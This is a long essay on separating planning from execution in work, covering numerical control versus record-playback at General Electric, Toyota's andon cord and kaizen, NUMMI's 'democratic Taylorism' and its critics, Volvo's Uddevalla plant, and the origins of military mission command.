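General Electric's engineers began work on record-playback in Schenectady, New York, in 1946, the year that a strike led by machinists shut the company's plants and won a raise of 18½ cents an hour. In 1947 they demonstrated a working system that reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch. It was about as accurate as the template-tracing machines then on sale, but hardly anyone wanted it. One visiting engineer said he wanted a machine to do what he said, not what he did. Earl Troup, who worked on applications at General Electric, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, feeds and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. He asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

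Noble found that the American military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also paid aircraft companies to install more than 100 numerically controlled machines and learn to use them.

Noble himself supplies much of the case that efficiency explains the choice of numerical control over record-playback. The Air Force needed parts that a tool had to cut while moving along four or five axes, which a machinist could not do by hand and so could not record. Numerical control also promised larger savings on templates and jigs. The record-playback system had some two hundred electronic tubes, and it copied any error in the template. Its engineers thought they could fix many of the faults, but the money ran out. General Electric sold its controls only to the builders of machine tools, so the small shops that might have liked record-playback never heard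 of it.

Noble replied that most metalworking jobs were well within a machinist's abilities. He blamed an "ideology of control" among engineers and managers for the neglect of a method that suited those jobs. The statements he collected are striking, but most come from interviews some thirty years later, and people at the time had several good reasons to prefer numerical control. The Air Force's requirements and money might have been enough to decide the matter.

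His evidence is stronger on who programmed the machines once a company had them. Two managers at the Connecticut plant told Noble that operators could not set speeds and feeds, then that they could not understand the programming language. When he pointed out that the operators had set speeds on the old machines and were already reading the tapes, the managers admitted that they did not want operators to program. Another company let a group of operators work without a foreman, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Scrap and absenteeism fell, but managers ended the experiment after a few years, when the union wanted to extend it to other areas and plants. They seem more likely to have ended it because they feared a stronger union than because of output, though scrap may have fallen partly because the operators were getting special attention.

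Small shops often used numerical control differently. In a letter to the New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that he had never seen it succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He said that small shops bought it because it was a practical way to make batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that the machinist now planned the cutting as well as supervising it. Kuttner claimed that job shops, which make parts to order, had about 90 percent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of them.

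In *Automation and skill*, Adler (1987) reviewed research from several countries and likewise concluded that automation generally works best when it builds on workers' skills. These findings count against the prediction that automation must deskill workers, but they also support part of Noble's case. If a machinist in a small shop could program the machine, a large plant that sent the programming to an office chose to organize the work that way.

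Control and profit are hard to separate as motives, because an employer who breaks workers' limits on output gains both. The motives can be distinguished only where control costs money, and company accounts seldom show such cases. Noble observed that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had paid for itself, and that the figures they did have came from departments with a stake in the answer.

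### The alleged costs

Critics of separation allege that:

1. Planners make worse decisions because they lack local knowledge or get it too late.
2. Written instructions leave out skills that workers can't put into words.
3. Work slows or stops when workers do only what the plan says.
4. Workers lose time waiting for someone else to deal with what the planner didn't foresee.
5. Good ideas from the people doing the work don't make it into the standard method.
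6. The organization takes longer, and pays more, to change its products or methods.
7. Workers lose the ability to plan, and with it the ability to notice a bad plan.
8. Workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power over pay and conditions.
9. Managers keep separation for the sake of control even where another arrangement would produce more.
10. Workers get bored, hold back effort or quit.

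## How Toyota gave problem detection to line workers through andon, jidoka and kaizen

Several of these costs begin with a plan that is wrong in a way only the worker can see. The machinist with the half-hard forging could follow a bad instruction card, quietly depart from it, or wait for the right boss. At Toyota, any worker can call for help at any moment, and the line stops if the help doesn't solve the problem. Workers still follow standardized work, a written sequence, timing and method at least as detailed as Taylor's cards, but they also help rewrite it. Lean production, the general name for methods modeled on Toyota's, depends on this combination.

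### From the loom to the assembly line

Jidoka is Toyota's principle that a machine or worker stops production when something is abnormal. It began with weaving. A power loom passes a crosswise thread (the weft) between lengthwise threads (the warp). If a thread breaks and the loom keeps running, it produces damaged cloth until somebody notices. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company, developed a loom that stopped itself when the weft broke or ran out. According to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, the loom his firm sold from 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke.

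On the Type G loom of 1924, each warp thread held up a piece of sheet metal. AllAboutLean's *Examples of Jidoka* explains that when a thread broke, the metal dropped into the path of a moving bar, and the blocked bar stopped the loom. A worker still had to repair the thread, but no longer had to watch for breaks and so could run several looms.

Toyota later applied the principle to people. An andon is a cord or button, with a signal board, that lets a line worker report a problem and stop the line. According to Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book about the Toyota production chief Taiichi Ohno, the first one was on an engine machining line. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) dates it to about the 1950s. A worker who expected to fall behind pushed a button that lit a yellow lamp. If the team had not caught up by a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped.

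Ford had similar equipment by 1931. At its River Rouge complex, a worker could stop the conveyor by pulling an overhead cord, and managers expected him to do so when something went wrong. A light then came on in a control room, and staff there sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota executives studied River Rouge in 1950, but nobody has shown that they copied the cord.

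### One pull of the cord

*Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) describes how a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, installs the right-front seat of a Camry. The job has seven tasks and takes 55 seconds, during which the car moves through the worker's zone. Marks on the floor divide the zone into tenths. He should finish task 4, installing the front bolts, after 31 seconds. If he is still on it when he passes the sixth mark, at 33 seconds, both he and his team leader can see that he is behind.

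Suppose a bolt has jammed. The pull might then go as follows, assuming that the team leader takes eight seconds to arrive:

| Seconds into the job | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The worker pulls the cord. His station number lights up on the board and a tune plays. | The worker |
| 33 to 41 | The team leader reads the number and goes to the station while the line keeps moving. | Nobody, because the leader has to go |
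| 41 to 55 | They try to free the bolt. If they succeed, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. | The team leader |
| 55 | If nobody has pulled the cord again, the line stops. | Nobody, because the stop is automatic |
| After 55 | The leader gets more help if necessary. Another pull restarts the line. | The team leader, or someone higher up |

The line stops at a fixed position, where each worker has finished a complete job, because interrupting a job halfway through could cause new mistakes. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), drawing on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, explains that small stocks of cars between segments keep the neighboring segments running for a while when one stops. Those stocks hold about ten minutes' work at most.

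After the first pull, the line will stop unless someone acts. The worker doesn't have to persuade a boss that the problem is serious enough to stop the line. He doesn't have to describe it well either, because the leader comes and looks at the bolt. This avoids some of the difficulty of passing tacit knowledge up a hierarchy, at least when the trouble is visible at the station.

Toyota's workers must ask for help as soon as they have a problem, even one they might be able to fix, whereas the workers in Garicano's model ask only when they are stuck. Spear and Bowen note that Toyota's rule surprises managers elsewhere, who encourage people to try on their own first. Toyota reasons that when a worker fixes a problem alone, nobody else learns of it, and that if the worker asks later, evidence of the cause may be gone.

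Asking this often is practical only if the person who answers has time. Someone at Toyota once asked Ohno what standardized work could mean for support staff, who can't know where the next problem will be. He said they should start moving as soon as the lamp flashed. Harada warned managers against giving team leaders routine production work just because the board was dark. He thought team leaders should use quiet periods to look into the causes of earlier calls.

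### How a standard changes

A deviation is visible only if there is a standard to deviate from. Spear and Bowen contrast the Camry job with seat installation at a typical American plant, where operators know they must tighten four bolts. Some start with the front bolts and others with the rear. Some tighten each bolt as they go, and others put them all in before tightening any. If a seat later comes loose, it is hard to tell which method was responsible.

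At Georgetown, every seat installation tests whether the worker can do the job as written and whether doing it that way produces a sound seat. If he can't keep to the sequence, he needs training or a different method. If he follows the sequence and the seat is still loose, the method is wrong.

Kaizen means continually making small improvements to the standard method, drawing on proposals from the people who do the work. At NUMMI, the California plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together from 1984, all workers learned a procedure for it. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) lists the steps: define the problem and a goal, analyze the problem, think of possible solutions, choose and plan one, carry it out, and evaluate the result.

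Suppose workers have pulled the cord three times in a week because a seat's front bolts jammed. The team finds that bolts jam when the wrench starts them at an angle, and someone proposes starting them by hand. Before the trial, the team predicts that the jams will stop and each seat will take two seconds longer. If the jams stop but the job takes five seconds longer, the team looks for a way to save time elsewhere in the job, perhaps by moving the bolts closer to the car. When the method works, the team leader gets the other shift's agreement and writes it into the standard, and everyone installs seats that way.

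Toyota's teachers wanted workers to predict how much each change would help. Spear and Bowen watched a factory group report that it had cut the time for switching a machine between parts from 15 minutes to seven and a half. The group's goal had been five. Hajime Ohba, who ran Toyota's support center for suppliers, asked why they had missed it. He wanted them to see that they had hoped for five minutes without working out how much time each change should save, so they couldn't learn which of their assumptions had been wrong.

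Toyota's workers only partly write their own standards. In a 1992 booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *Toyota's 1992 View* (2026), Toyota claimed that the same employees establish the guidelines and carry them out, but the booklet also put the team leader in charge of standardized work. A NUMMI manager told Adler that in Japan the leader usually did the analysis alone. At NUMMI, the workers timed one another with stopwatches because they had a history of conflict with industrial engineers and would not have trusted a standard that came from above.

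Spear and Bowen offer suggestive evidence that this improves production. At a mattress factory owned by Aisin Seiki, a Toyota supplier, workers who had only followed standard procedures learned to redesign their own work. They changed how they attached the edging tape and cut defects by 90 percent. The factory's productivity doubled between 1986 and 1997, but its daily output also more than tripled, which may explain part of the gain.

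The two researchers studied more than 40 plants over four years and inferred four unwritten rules. Toyota specifies all work in detail, sends every request directly to one designated person, gives each product a single simple path, and has people at the lowest possible level make improvements as experiments, guided by a teacher. The rules help explain how the parts of the system fit together. But one of the researchers had spent five months on a Toyota support team, and the researchers did not test what happens when a company adopts the rules.

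### What a stop costs

In *The triumph of lean production*, the BBC reporter Schifferes (2007) describes watching a worker at Georgetown pull the cord over a faulty seatbelt fitting. Whether that was worth it depends on how many cars would otherwise have had the fault.

Assume that a stop idles the 100 people on her segment for one minute, and that labor costs $45 an hour. The stop then costs $75. Assume also that repairing the fitting after the car has left the line takes an extra hour of work, or $45, because somebody has to remove the seat. Let p be the probability that she is right about the fault and n the number of cars that will have it before someone downstream notices. Stopping pays if

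p × n × $45 > $75, or p × n > 1.67.

On these figures, a single bad fitting doesn't justify a stop, even if she is certain of it, because tagging the car and repairing it later is cheaper. But a bad batch of fittings or a badly set tool spoils another car every 55 seconds. If she is certain of such a fault, stopping is justified once it would otherwise spoil two cars. If she thinks the chance of a fault is 50 percent, the number rises to four. At 10 percent it is 17, which the line builds in about 16 minutes.

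The break-even point falls if some faults reach customers. If inspectors miss one bad fitting in ten and each miss costs $1,000 to fix, not counting any injury, the expected cost per faulty car rises from $45 to about $140. She should then stop the line for a single car if she is more than about 53 percent sure it is faulty.

A stop costs much more if the plant can sell every car it makes and has no way to catch up. A one-minute stop then loses 1.1 cars, which costs about $3,300 at $3,000 of lost earnings per car. Even a fault that is certain to be real would have to affect 24 cars to justify the stop. A manager whose target is today's output will tend to reason this way, which may be sensible on a given day but still leave the plant with a growing backlog of repairs. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American-built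 vehicles needed rework, and that a bad enough backlog meant stopping the main plant to clear it.

Many pulls cost less than a one-minute stop because the leader solves the problem in time. Gary Convis, NUMMI's head of manufacturing, told Adler that final assembly had about 100 pulls a day and 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. With two shifts, that averages 36 seconds per pull, or $45 on the assumptions above. Toyota's approach still gave up a good deal of running time, about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift.

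This excludes the team leaders. With one for every six workers, the segment needs about 17, who together cost $765 an hour, as much as ten one-minute stops. They do other useful work, but they are an obvious target for cost cuts.

### Cords nobody pulled

Schifferes reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, cites a much higher figure from Toyota's virtual tour of the Georgetown plant, 5,000 pulls a day for about 2,000 vehicles. The two Toyota figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and one may cover only part of the plant. Even the lower figure is a thousand times Ford's, and it is very unlikely that Ford had so few problems by comparison.

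Schifferes attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker gave a fuller explanation to the consultant Mark Graban, who reports it in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders who were available to respond when workers pulled the cord. Then its finance department announced that it would compare Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without such leaders, and would abolish the role if it didn't prove its value. Liker thought the old habits prevailed as a result. He believed the approach would have worked with more time, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

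Mistrust and a lack of help can each teach workers not to pull the cord, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which was the cause. As Graban points out in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who pulls the cord immediately draws attention to himself, because a lamp lights up with his number on it and a supervisor comes over. If he lets a defect go, somebody else has to deal with it later. A worker who gets no help, or an irritated supervisor, has little reason to pull the cord again.

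NUMMI used Toyota's methods but still had trouble with how supervisors responded to the cord. Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissident group in the union, told Adler that supervisors had begun to run over and pull the cord again immediately, sometimes without asking what was wrong. He suspected that higher management was adding up the downtime each supervisor caused. Adler's later interviews suggest that the problem was temporary.

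More recent worker reviews show signs of the same pressure. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at Ford plants. Several said the line had to keep running whatever happened. He also found a 2019 review from Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, whose author complained that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers and could not help anyone. Sixty website reviews are weak evidence of how the Ford plants operate, but the Hino complaint describes exactly what Harada had warned against.

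A low count of cord pulls is ambiguous by itself. At NUMMI, Convis treated a gradual fall in pulls as a sign of better quality. He later ran Georgetown, where he told visitors that he expected workers only to come to work and pull the cord, according to Quality Digest. Miller reports that Ohno thought a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. To tell which, a manager would have to look at the defects that turn up later.

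### Stopping the line in a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adapted the cord for patient care. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes how its staff must stop and report anything that could harm a patient. Some of the hospital's leaders feared that once work stopped, they would never get it started again. Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, went ahead anyway. He asked executives to drop what they were doing and answer the alerts themselves, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*.

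One investigation concerned a handwritten prescription. About half of a group of doctors read the dose as 25 milligrams and the rest as 75. Virginia Mason Institute's *A Doctor's Courage* recounts that the prescribing doctor took the blame, but the investigators concluded that the clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped the order, because it also contained an abbreviation that called for a check.

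By the end of 2014 the hospital averaged 879 alerts a month and was aiming for 1,000. Professional liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. But the hospital's own institute reported this fall without a comparison group, and the hospital made other safety changes in those years. The number of alerts is better evidence for a narrower claim, that people outside a car factory will use such a system heavily if someone senior answers.

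The alerts had already begun when a patient named Mary McClinton died in November 2004 after someone injected her with an antiseptic by mistake. Virginia Mason Institute's *Terrible Tragedy — and Powerful Legacy — of Preventable Death* explains that three identical steel bowls in the room held the antiseptic, a contrast dye and saline, all clear liquids. The right to stop didn't help, because nothing looked wrong. If a rule had required a label on every bowl, an unlabeled one would have been an obvious reason to stop.

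### What Toyota kept

Workers can stop the line but have no say in what it makes. At NUMMI, Toyota designed the cars, and managers set the plant's production schedule and line speed, which they tried to keep steady for months. The line speed follows from the takt time, the interval at which a finished car has to leave the line to meet demand. Teams do not choose the takt time, but when it changes, Toyota asks each team to work out how to meet it, first by changing its procedures and then, if necessary, its equipment.

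Teams do not choose the factory's layout either. At the Aisin mattress plant, the plant manager led the change from three production lines to two, because he was responsible for how work flowed between them. Spear and Bowen's "lowest possible level" can therefore be quite high. This fits Hayek's argument, since a seat installer has no special knowledge of next month's orders or of congestion at the other end of the plant.

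A team has to agree its standard method with the other shift and with the teams before and after it on the line. A worker who finds a better method has to keep to the current one until the standard is changed, as Taylor's gang boss did, although at Toyota the worker may help test the change.

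## NUMMI and the dispute over whether lean production is reformed Taylorism

Some critics see lean production as a way to make people work harder and have called it "ultra-Taylorism". Its defenders reply that workers who help write the standard are no longer in the position of Taylor's machinists. Much of the argument has been about NUMMI, because Toyota's system replaced that of General Motors (GM) there in the same building, with the same union and largely the same workers.

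### Fremont before and after

GM opened the plant in Fremont, California, in 1963 and closed it in 1982. Strikes and mass sick calls had shut it down four times, and some workers spent their 42-minute lunch break in the bar across the street. Ted Holman, later a team leader at NUMMI, remembered a personnel manager telling new workers that GM had hired them the way it ordered sandpaper, and would put them back on the street when it didn't need them.

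In the 1984 joint venture, GM supplied the building, and Toyota invested $100 million and ran the plant. GM wanted to learn Toyota's system, while Toyota wanted experience with American labor and suppliers. Toyota had hoped to avoid the United Auto Workers (UAW), but GM offered no other site. About 85 percent of the first 2,200 production workers came from the old plant, as did the entire union leadership.

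Adler compares the two plants as follows:

| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | About 25% | 2.5% on average in the first four years |
| Grievances (formal complaints under the union contract) | Over 700 outstanding at closure | About 30 filed in four years |
| Labor hours per car | 43.1 (1978) | 20.8 (1986) |
| Consumer Reports reliability index | 2.6 to 3.0 | 3.6 to 3.8 |
| Industrial engineers defining work methods | 82 | None |

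Over 70 percent of NUMMI's workers also made suggestions each year, at an average of about six per employee. By 1991 participation was above 85 percent.

The hours and reliability scores come from John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had been a quality engineer at NUMMI. His 1986 comparison of four plants also included Toyota's Takaoka factory, at 18.0 hours per car, and GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, at 40.7. The comparison grew into a large international study (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012).

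Not all of these comparisons are like for like. The 700 grievances were a backlog, while the 30 were all that workers filed. Under NUMMI's strict attendance rule, repeated absences led to warnings and then dismissal, and more than 80 people lost their jobs. Some of the difference in hours came from the cars and the equipment. When Krafcik adjusted for factors such as the number of welds, the degree of automation and the size of the car, Framingham's figure fell to 30.8 hours and NUMMI's to 19.6. NUMMI still needed 36 percent less labor.

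### Adler's thesis

Adler was struck that workers seemed to prefer NUMMI even though it regulated their movements much more closely than GM had. GM's official standard at Fremont kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of every minute, though 35 seconds was not unusual in practice. At NUMMI, workers were busy for about 57 seconds of every minute.

Joel Smith, a UAW official, told Adler that in American car plants an industrial engineer usually sat in his office, calculated from a manual how long each movement should take, and handed the result to the foreman. The foreman nodded, then redesigned the job to his own liking. The worker also nodded, then did the job however he could, except perhaps when the boss walked past. If this was how Fremont worked, planning and execution were strictly separated on paper, but workers did much of the planning themselves, and nobody could check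 their plans or pass them on.

At NUMMI the teams worked out the methods, and an engineer came down to the line if they needed one. Holman thought the engineers at his old plant had been ignorant rather than stupid, because they couldn't tell from an office that a job went badly because the parts sat too low or a hose was in the way. Bill Borton, who managed the department that pressed steel into body panels, said NUMMI could adapt to a new line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year in a plant where engineers had to recalculate every job. One of his press lines went from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years, and he credited training and workers' suggestions with over 90 percent of the increase. Borton had reason to make his department look good, but such gains are what one would expect if the workers had local knowledge that the engineers lacked.

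Adler called the arrangement "democratic Taylorism". He separated Taylor's technique of studying and standardizing a job from the question of who has authority over the resulting standard. In the "despotic" form, managers impose the standard on workers they expect to shirk. In the democratic form, workers help develop the standard and follow it largely because they can see that it works. Taylor might not have recognized the democratic form as his own, since he wrote that the duty of enforcing standards "rests with the management alone".

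Calling NUMMI's system "democratic" is generous. Bob Silva, the dissident team leader, described a supervisor telling one team that the night shift had already analyzed its job and that this was now the way to do it. The team was free to do its own analysis but too overloaded to find the time.

In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Adler and Bryan Borys extended the idea to organizations in general. Coercive rules are meant to make reluctant people comply, and enabling rules help people do their work well. They proposed four signs of an enabling procedure: its users can repair it when it fails, know the reasons for its steps, see how their own part fits into the whole, and can depart from it when circumstances require. NUMMI does well on the first three. Workers could stop the line and propose changes to the standard, they had often timed the steps themselves, and Borton's department held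 monthly meetings about sales, scrap and energy costs. NUMMI does less well on the fourth, because workers had to keep to the standard until the team changed it, although one team leader said he made small adjustments for his height.

By this distinction, two equally detailed instruction cards can have quite different effects, so how much detail a rule gives about workers' movements doesn't show how much they resent it.

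### Management by stress

The labor writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter gave a much darker account of the same system in *Choosing Sides* (1988), calling it "management by stress". Against the Current (1989), a socialist magazine, explained that the name refers to stress as the force that drives and regulates production. Managers remove the spare parts, people and seconds that used to absorb problems, then watch where the line breaks down. The lamps bring help to overloaded workers, but managers can also use them to judge how far they can push those workers. If no lamps light up for a while, managers can conclude that there is slack and speed up the line or take a worker away.

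The system could also turn workers against one another. NUMMI had no regular replacements for absent workers, so the team leader usually filled in and could no longer help anyone else. Parker and Slaughter argued that one person's absence made the job harder for the whole team because managers had organized the work that way.

Some of the workers Adler interviewed agreed with parts of this. Carlos Romero said that managers kept people in line by hinting that the plant could close, since few other employers would pay workers with little education $13 an hour. Another worker reported thinking about closure every day. Romero also saw no point in telling managers that he had seconds to spare, because they would only fill them with more work. "I'm no fool," he said. The same reasoning led workers at Midvale to soldier, though they feared a lower piece rate rather than a heavier job.

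Lamar Huntzinger complained that the standards often omitted tasks such as fetching parts from a bin or replacing a broken tool, and that he had to rush to make up the time. So a plan could be incomplete even when workers helped write it. Yet Romero, Huntzinger and Silva all preferred NUMMI to the old plant, and in the company's anonymous surveys, the share of workers who said they were satisfied rose to about 90 percent by 1991.

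A rough calculation suggests that the critics were right about effort. After Krafcik's adjustments, hourly workers put 26.2 hours into a car at Framingham and 16.3 at NUMMI. Suppose that Framingham's workers, like those at Fremont under the official standard, were busy for 45 seconds of each minute. Each car would then have taken 19.7 hours of actual work at Framingham, compared with 15.5 at NUMMI, so better methods would have cut the work by about a fifth. That would explain roughly half of NUMMI's advantage, and the other half would come from its workers being busy for more of each minute. If Framingham's workers were busy for only 35 seconds of each minute, a car took 15.3 hours of actual work there, and better methods explain none of the advantage.

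The calculation assumes that Framingham's pace was like Fremont's and that all hourly workers worked at the pace of the line. It also leaves out quality, which idle seconds don't explain. Holman said he went home less tired from NUMMI, because at Fremont he had worked in bursts to build up a stock of parts and earn a few minutes' rest. But a large part of the productivity gain seems to have come from people working more of the time.

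Silva told Adler that the real test would come when demand picked up. In 1988 poor sales had left the plant running at under 60 percent of capacity, and much of the early praise for NUMMI comes from those slack years. Introducing a new car in 1993 was a harder test. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) report in *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* that safety regulators cited the company for paying too little attention to ergonomics, the fit between a job and the worker's body, during the changeover.

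*Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) reports that the citations followed a sharp rise in injuries. Teams had been free to decide how often their members swapped jobs, and over the years fewer teams had rotated. Some workers held on to the easier jobs, and others had minor injuries that kept them from doing the hard ones. The company then made rotation compulsory. This complicates both sides' positions, since the teams' own decisions had contributed to the strain and a rule from above was part of the remedy. Adler and colleagues concluded that involving workers does not remove the conflict between their interests and those of managers. They thought managers were more likely to find safety worth improving where they depended on workers' involvement and also faced a strong employee voice and strong regulators.

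### The alternative at Uddevalla

Volvo had departed much further from Taylor. Its plant in Uddevalla, on Sweden's west coast, had no assembly line. From 1989 small teams worked side by side, each building whole cars from kits of parts that a largely automated system collected. A worker's cycle lasted hours instead of a minute, and teams chose their own leaders and had wide latitude over how to do the work. Volvo designed the plant this way mainly because Swedes had plenty of other job options and did not want to work on assembly lines.

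In November 1992 Volvo announced that it would close Uddevalla. Adler and the sociologist Robert Cole then compared the plant with NUMMI in *Designed for Learning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1993) and judged NUMMI the better model for work of this kind. The Swedish researcher Christian Berggren, who had evaluated Uddevalla, answered them in the same journal's *Point/Counterpoint*. Both cases appear, with most of the figures below, in the collection *Enriching Production* (Sandberg, 1995).

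| | NUMMI | Uddevalla |
|---|---|---|
| Work cycle | About 1 minute | 1.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hours per car, without salaried staff | 17.5 (1986) | 36 (October 1992) |
| Problems reported by buyers per 100 cars | 83 (1992) | 124 (1992 models) |
| Absence | About 3% | About 22% (1990), including long-term disability |

Adler and Cole conceded that Uddevalla would be the more desirable place to work and that its workers learned more as individuals, but they argued that the plant as a whole learned less. At NUMMI, one-minute jobs followed written steps, so a faulty step showed up at once and others could copy the remedy. An assembler at Uddevalla knew how long a two-hour cycle had taken but not which part had gone slowly, and teams had no written method to which they could add improvements. The head of the design project told Adler and Cole that the planners hadn't given much thought to how one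 group might learn from another.

Berggren replied that Uddevalla had learned quickly. The plant needed 59 hours per car at the end of 1990 and 36 in the second half of October 1992. One of its most consistently productive teams was a pair of women who built one complete car a day. After the yearly model change, the plant returned to its normal pace in half the time Volvo's assembly line in Gothenburg needed. It could also build cars to order in any sequence, whereas a line needs an even mix of simple and complicated ones. By late 1992 buyers had specified 70 percent of Uddevalla's cars, compared with 35 percent at Gothenburg, and within a year the wait for a car had fallen from two months to one.

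The table exaggerates NUMMI's advantage, because the two plants built different cars and their hours may not cover exactly the same work. Adler and Cole themselves noted that the industry ranked Toyota's designs first for ease of manufacture and Volvo's fifteenth. Sweden's sick pay was also much more generous. Gothenburg is a fairer comparison for Uddevalla, since it built similar cars for the same company on an ordinary line. Uddevalla matched Gothenburg's productivity in mid-1991, fell behind early in 1992, and had caught up again by the time of the announcement. American buyers reported 124 problems per 100 cars from Uddevalla and 144 from Gothenburg.

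Berggren's figures therefore refute the prediction that building whole cars must be hopelessly inefficient, but they don't show that Uddevalla could have caught up with NUMMI, because new plants usually improve fast and Gothenburg was not a very productive factory by European standards. Berggren's evidence also supports Adler and Cole on one point. Volvo had expected skilled, motivated teams to produce high quality more or less automatically, but quality improved markedly only after new managers introduced systematic checks in 1992.

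Uddevalla's closure does little to settle the dispute. Volvo's sales of large cars had dropped by 30 percent in three years, and Uddevalla was an obvious plant to cut because it had no body or paint shop. Volvo estimated that closing Uddevalla and Kalmar, another small plant, would save 350 million kronor a year, but Berggren found that 100 million of this was only an accounting change and disputed most of the rest.

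### Rival explanations

NUMMI may have succeeded because workers were afraid of losing their jobs again, because the company had picked the best of them, because it won them over during training, or because its methods were better. More than one of these explanations may be true.

The workers had reason to be afraid. At the end of 1983, 40 percent of the people who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries earned about 40 percent less on average. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, agreed that this made people more receptive. But he pointed out that many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving as NUMMI did, because their managers kept managing the same way. Fear also explains why people worked hard better than it explains why they made suggestions, since a frightened worker has good reason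 to hide an idea that might eliminate someone's job.

NUMMI had given its workers less reason to fear that a better method would cost them their jobs. It had promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake, and during the slump of 1987 and 1988 managers moved surplus workers into training and improvement projects. Workers were still afraid that the plant would fail, and having that fear without as much of the other is probably close to ideal for an employer who wants ideas.

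Selection seems to have mattered less. Applicants went through three days of tests, but Adler estimates that the tests eliminated only about 800 of 3,200, and NUMMI hired union activists who had sued to block the joint venture. But GM chose the 16 managers it sent for qualities such as humility and the ability to listen, and Toyota supplied more than 30 managers and coordinators of its own. Training may have had a strong effect at first, since the earliest team leaders spent three weeks at Takaoka. Silva suspected that the purpose was to show them how hard Japanese workers had to work. That effect would probably have faded, but NUMMI's quality and productivity were still excellent in 1995.

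Toyota's methods were not enough by themselves to produce NUMMI's success. Berggren cited two other unionized plants with Japanese partners, Mazda's in Flat Rock, Michigan, and one that GM ran with Suzuki in Ontario. Both followed the same ideas about production and work design as NUMMI but were much less successful. A personnel manager at Flat Rock told him in 1993 that the plant had "a very unhappy workforce".

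The managers, the car, the contract and the methods all changed together at NUMMI, so this one case cannot show how much each contributed. Adler's main study also rests on interviews with only 16 people, and he called its conclusions provisional. Still, NUMMI shows that Fremont's workers could build good cars, although their old plant's record might have suggested otherwise. It also shows that very detailed standards do not always alienate workers or prevent improvement, at least where workers have some say in the standards and little reason to fear the consequences of improving them.

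### Slow to copy, and closed in 2010

GM had joined the venture to learn, and it arranged short tours of the plant for its staff. Yet in 1993, according to figures Adler cites, only 6 percent of workers in the American manufacturers' own assembly plants belonged to production teams. He suggests that managers at these companies saw teams as a threat to their control of the shop floor, which they had spent decades protecting by giving workers individual jobs. The companies had also narrowed the gap with the Japanese through technical changes that did not alter how work was organized. Smith thought visitors tended to pick out one feature of NUMMI and assume it explained the plant's success. A visitor could easily copy the cord or the teams but leave out the promise of job security, without which workers had less reason to offer their ideas.

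GM withdrew from NUMMI in 2009, during its bankruptcy, and Toyota ended production there on April 1, 2010. About 4,700 people lost their jobs in the closure, which some workers had told Adler they feared. Like Volvo's decision on Uddevalla, the closure came in a deep slump, so it is poor evidence about how well the plant worked.

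## Mission command, or orders that state the purpose and leave the method open

Many Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The subordinate therefore does much of the planning that Taylor would have kept in the office. Armies do this because the enemy is trying to spoil their plans, and a plan may fail when nobody can reach headquarters. A team at Toyota can keep to its standard until the people concerned agree to change it, because the next car will be much like the last.

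Hayek's point about the man on the spot is more urgent here, because a report can go out of date on its way up. The purpose of an order usually stays valid longer than its details. The military newsletter The Tactical Notebook has translated an example by Spohn, a German military writer of the early twentieth century. A regiment attacks with two battalions in front and a third behind, and its commander sees a threat on his left. Spohn thought the commander should tell the third battalion only to cover the regiment's left flank. If he also tells it to occupy Cherry Hill, the order may be right at that moment. But once the regiment has moved forward, a battalion on the hill no longer protects it, and he has to send another order.

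### From Jena to the regulations of 1906

Histories of mission command usually begin in October 1806, when Napoleon's forces crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) opens with the French marshal Ney pushing into the line at Jena without orders, while Prussian infantry halt and form up as if on parade, within range of French skirmishers. Ney got too far ahead, and the French troops beside him had to fight their way up to relieve him. Armies had also grown too large for one man to direct from a hilltop. After the defeat, reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau wanted officers who were able and eager to act independently.

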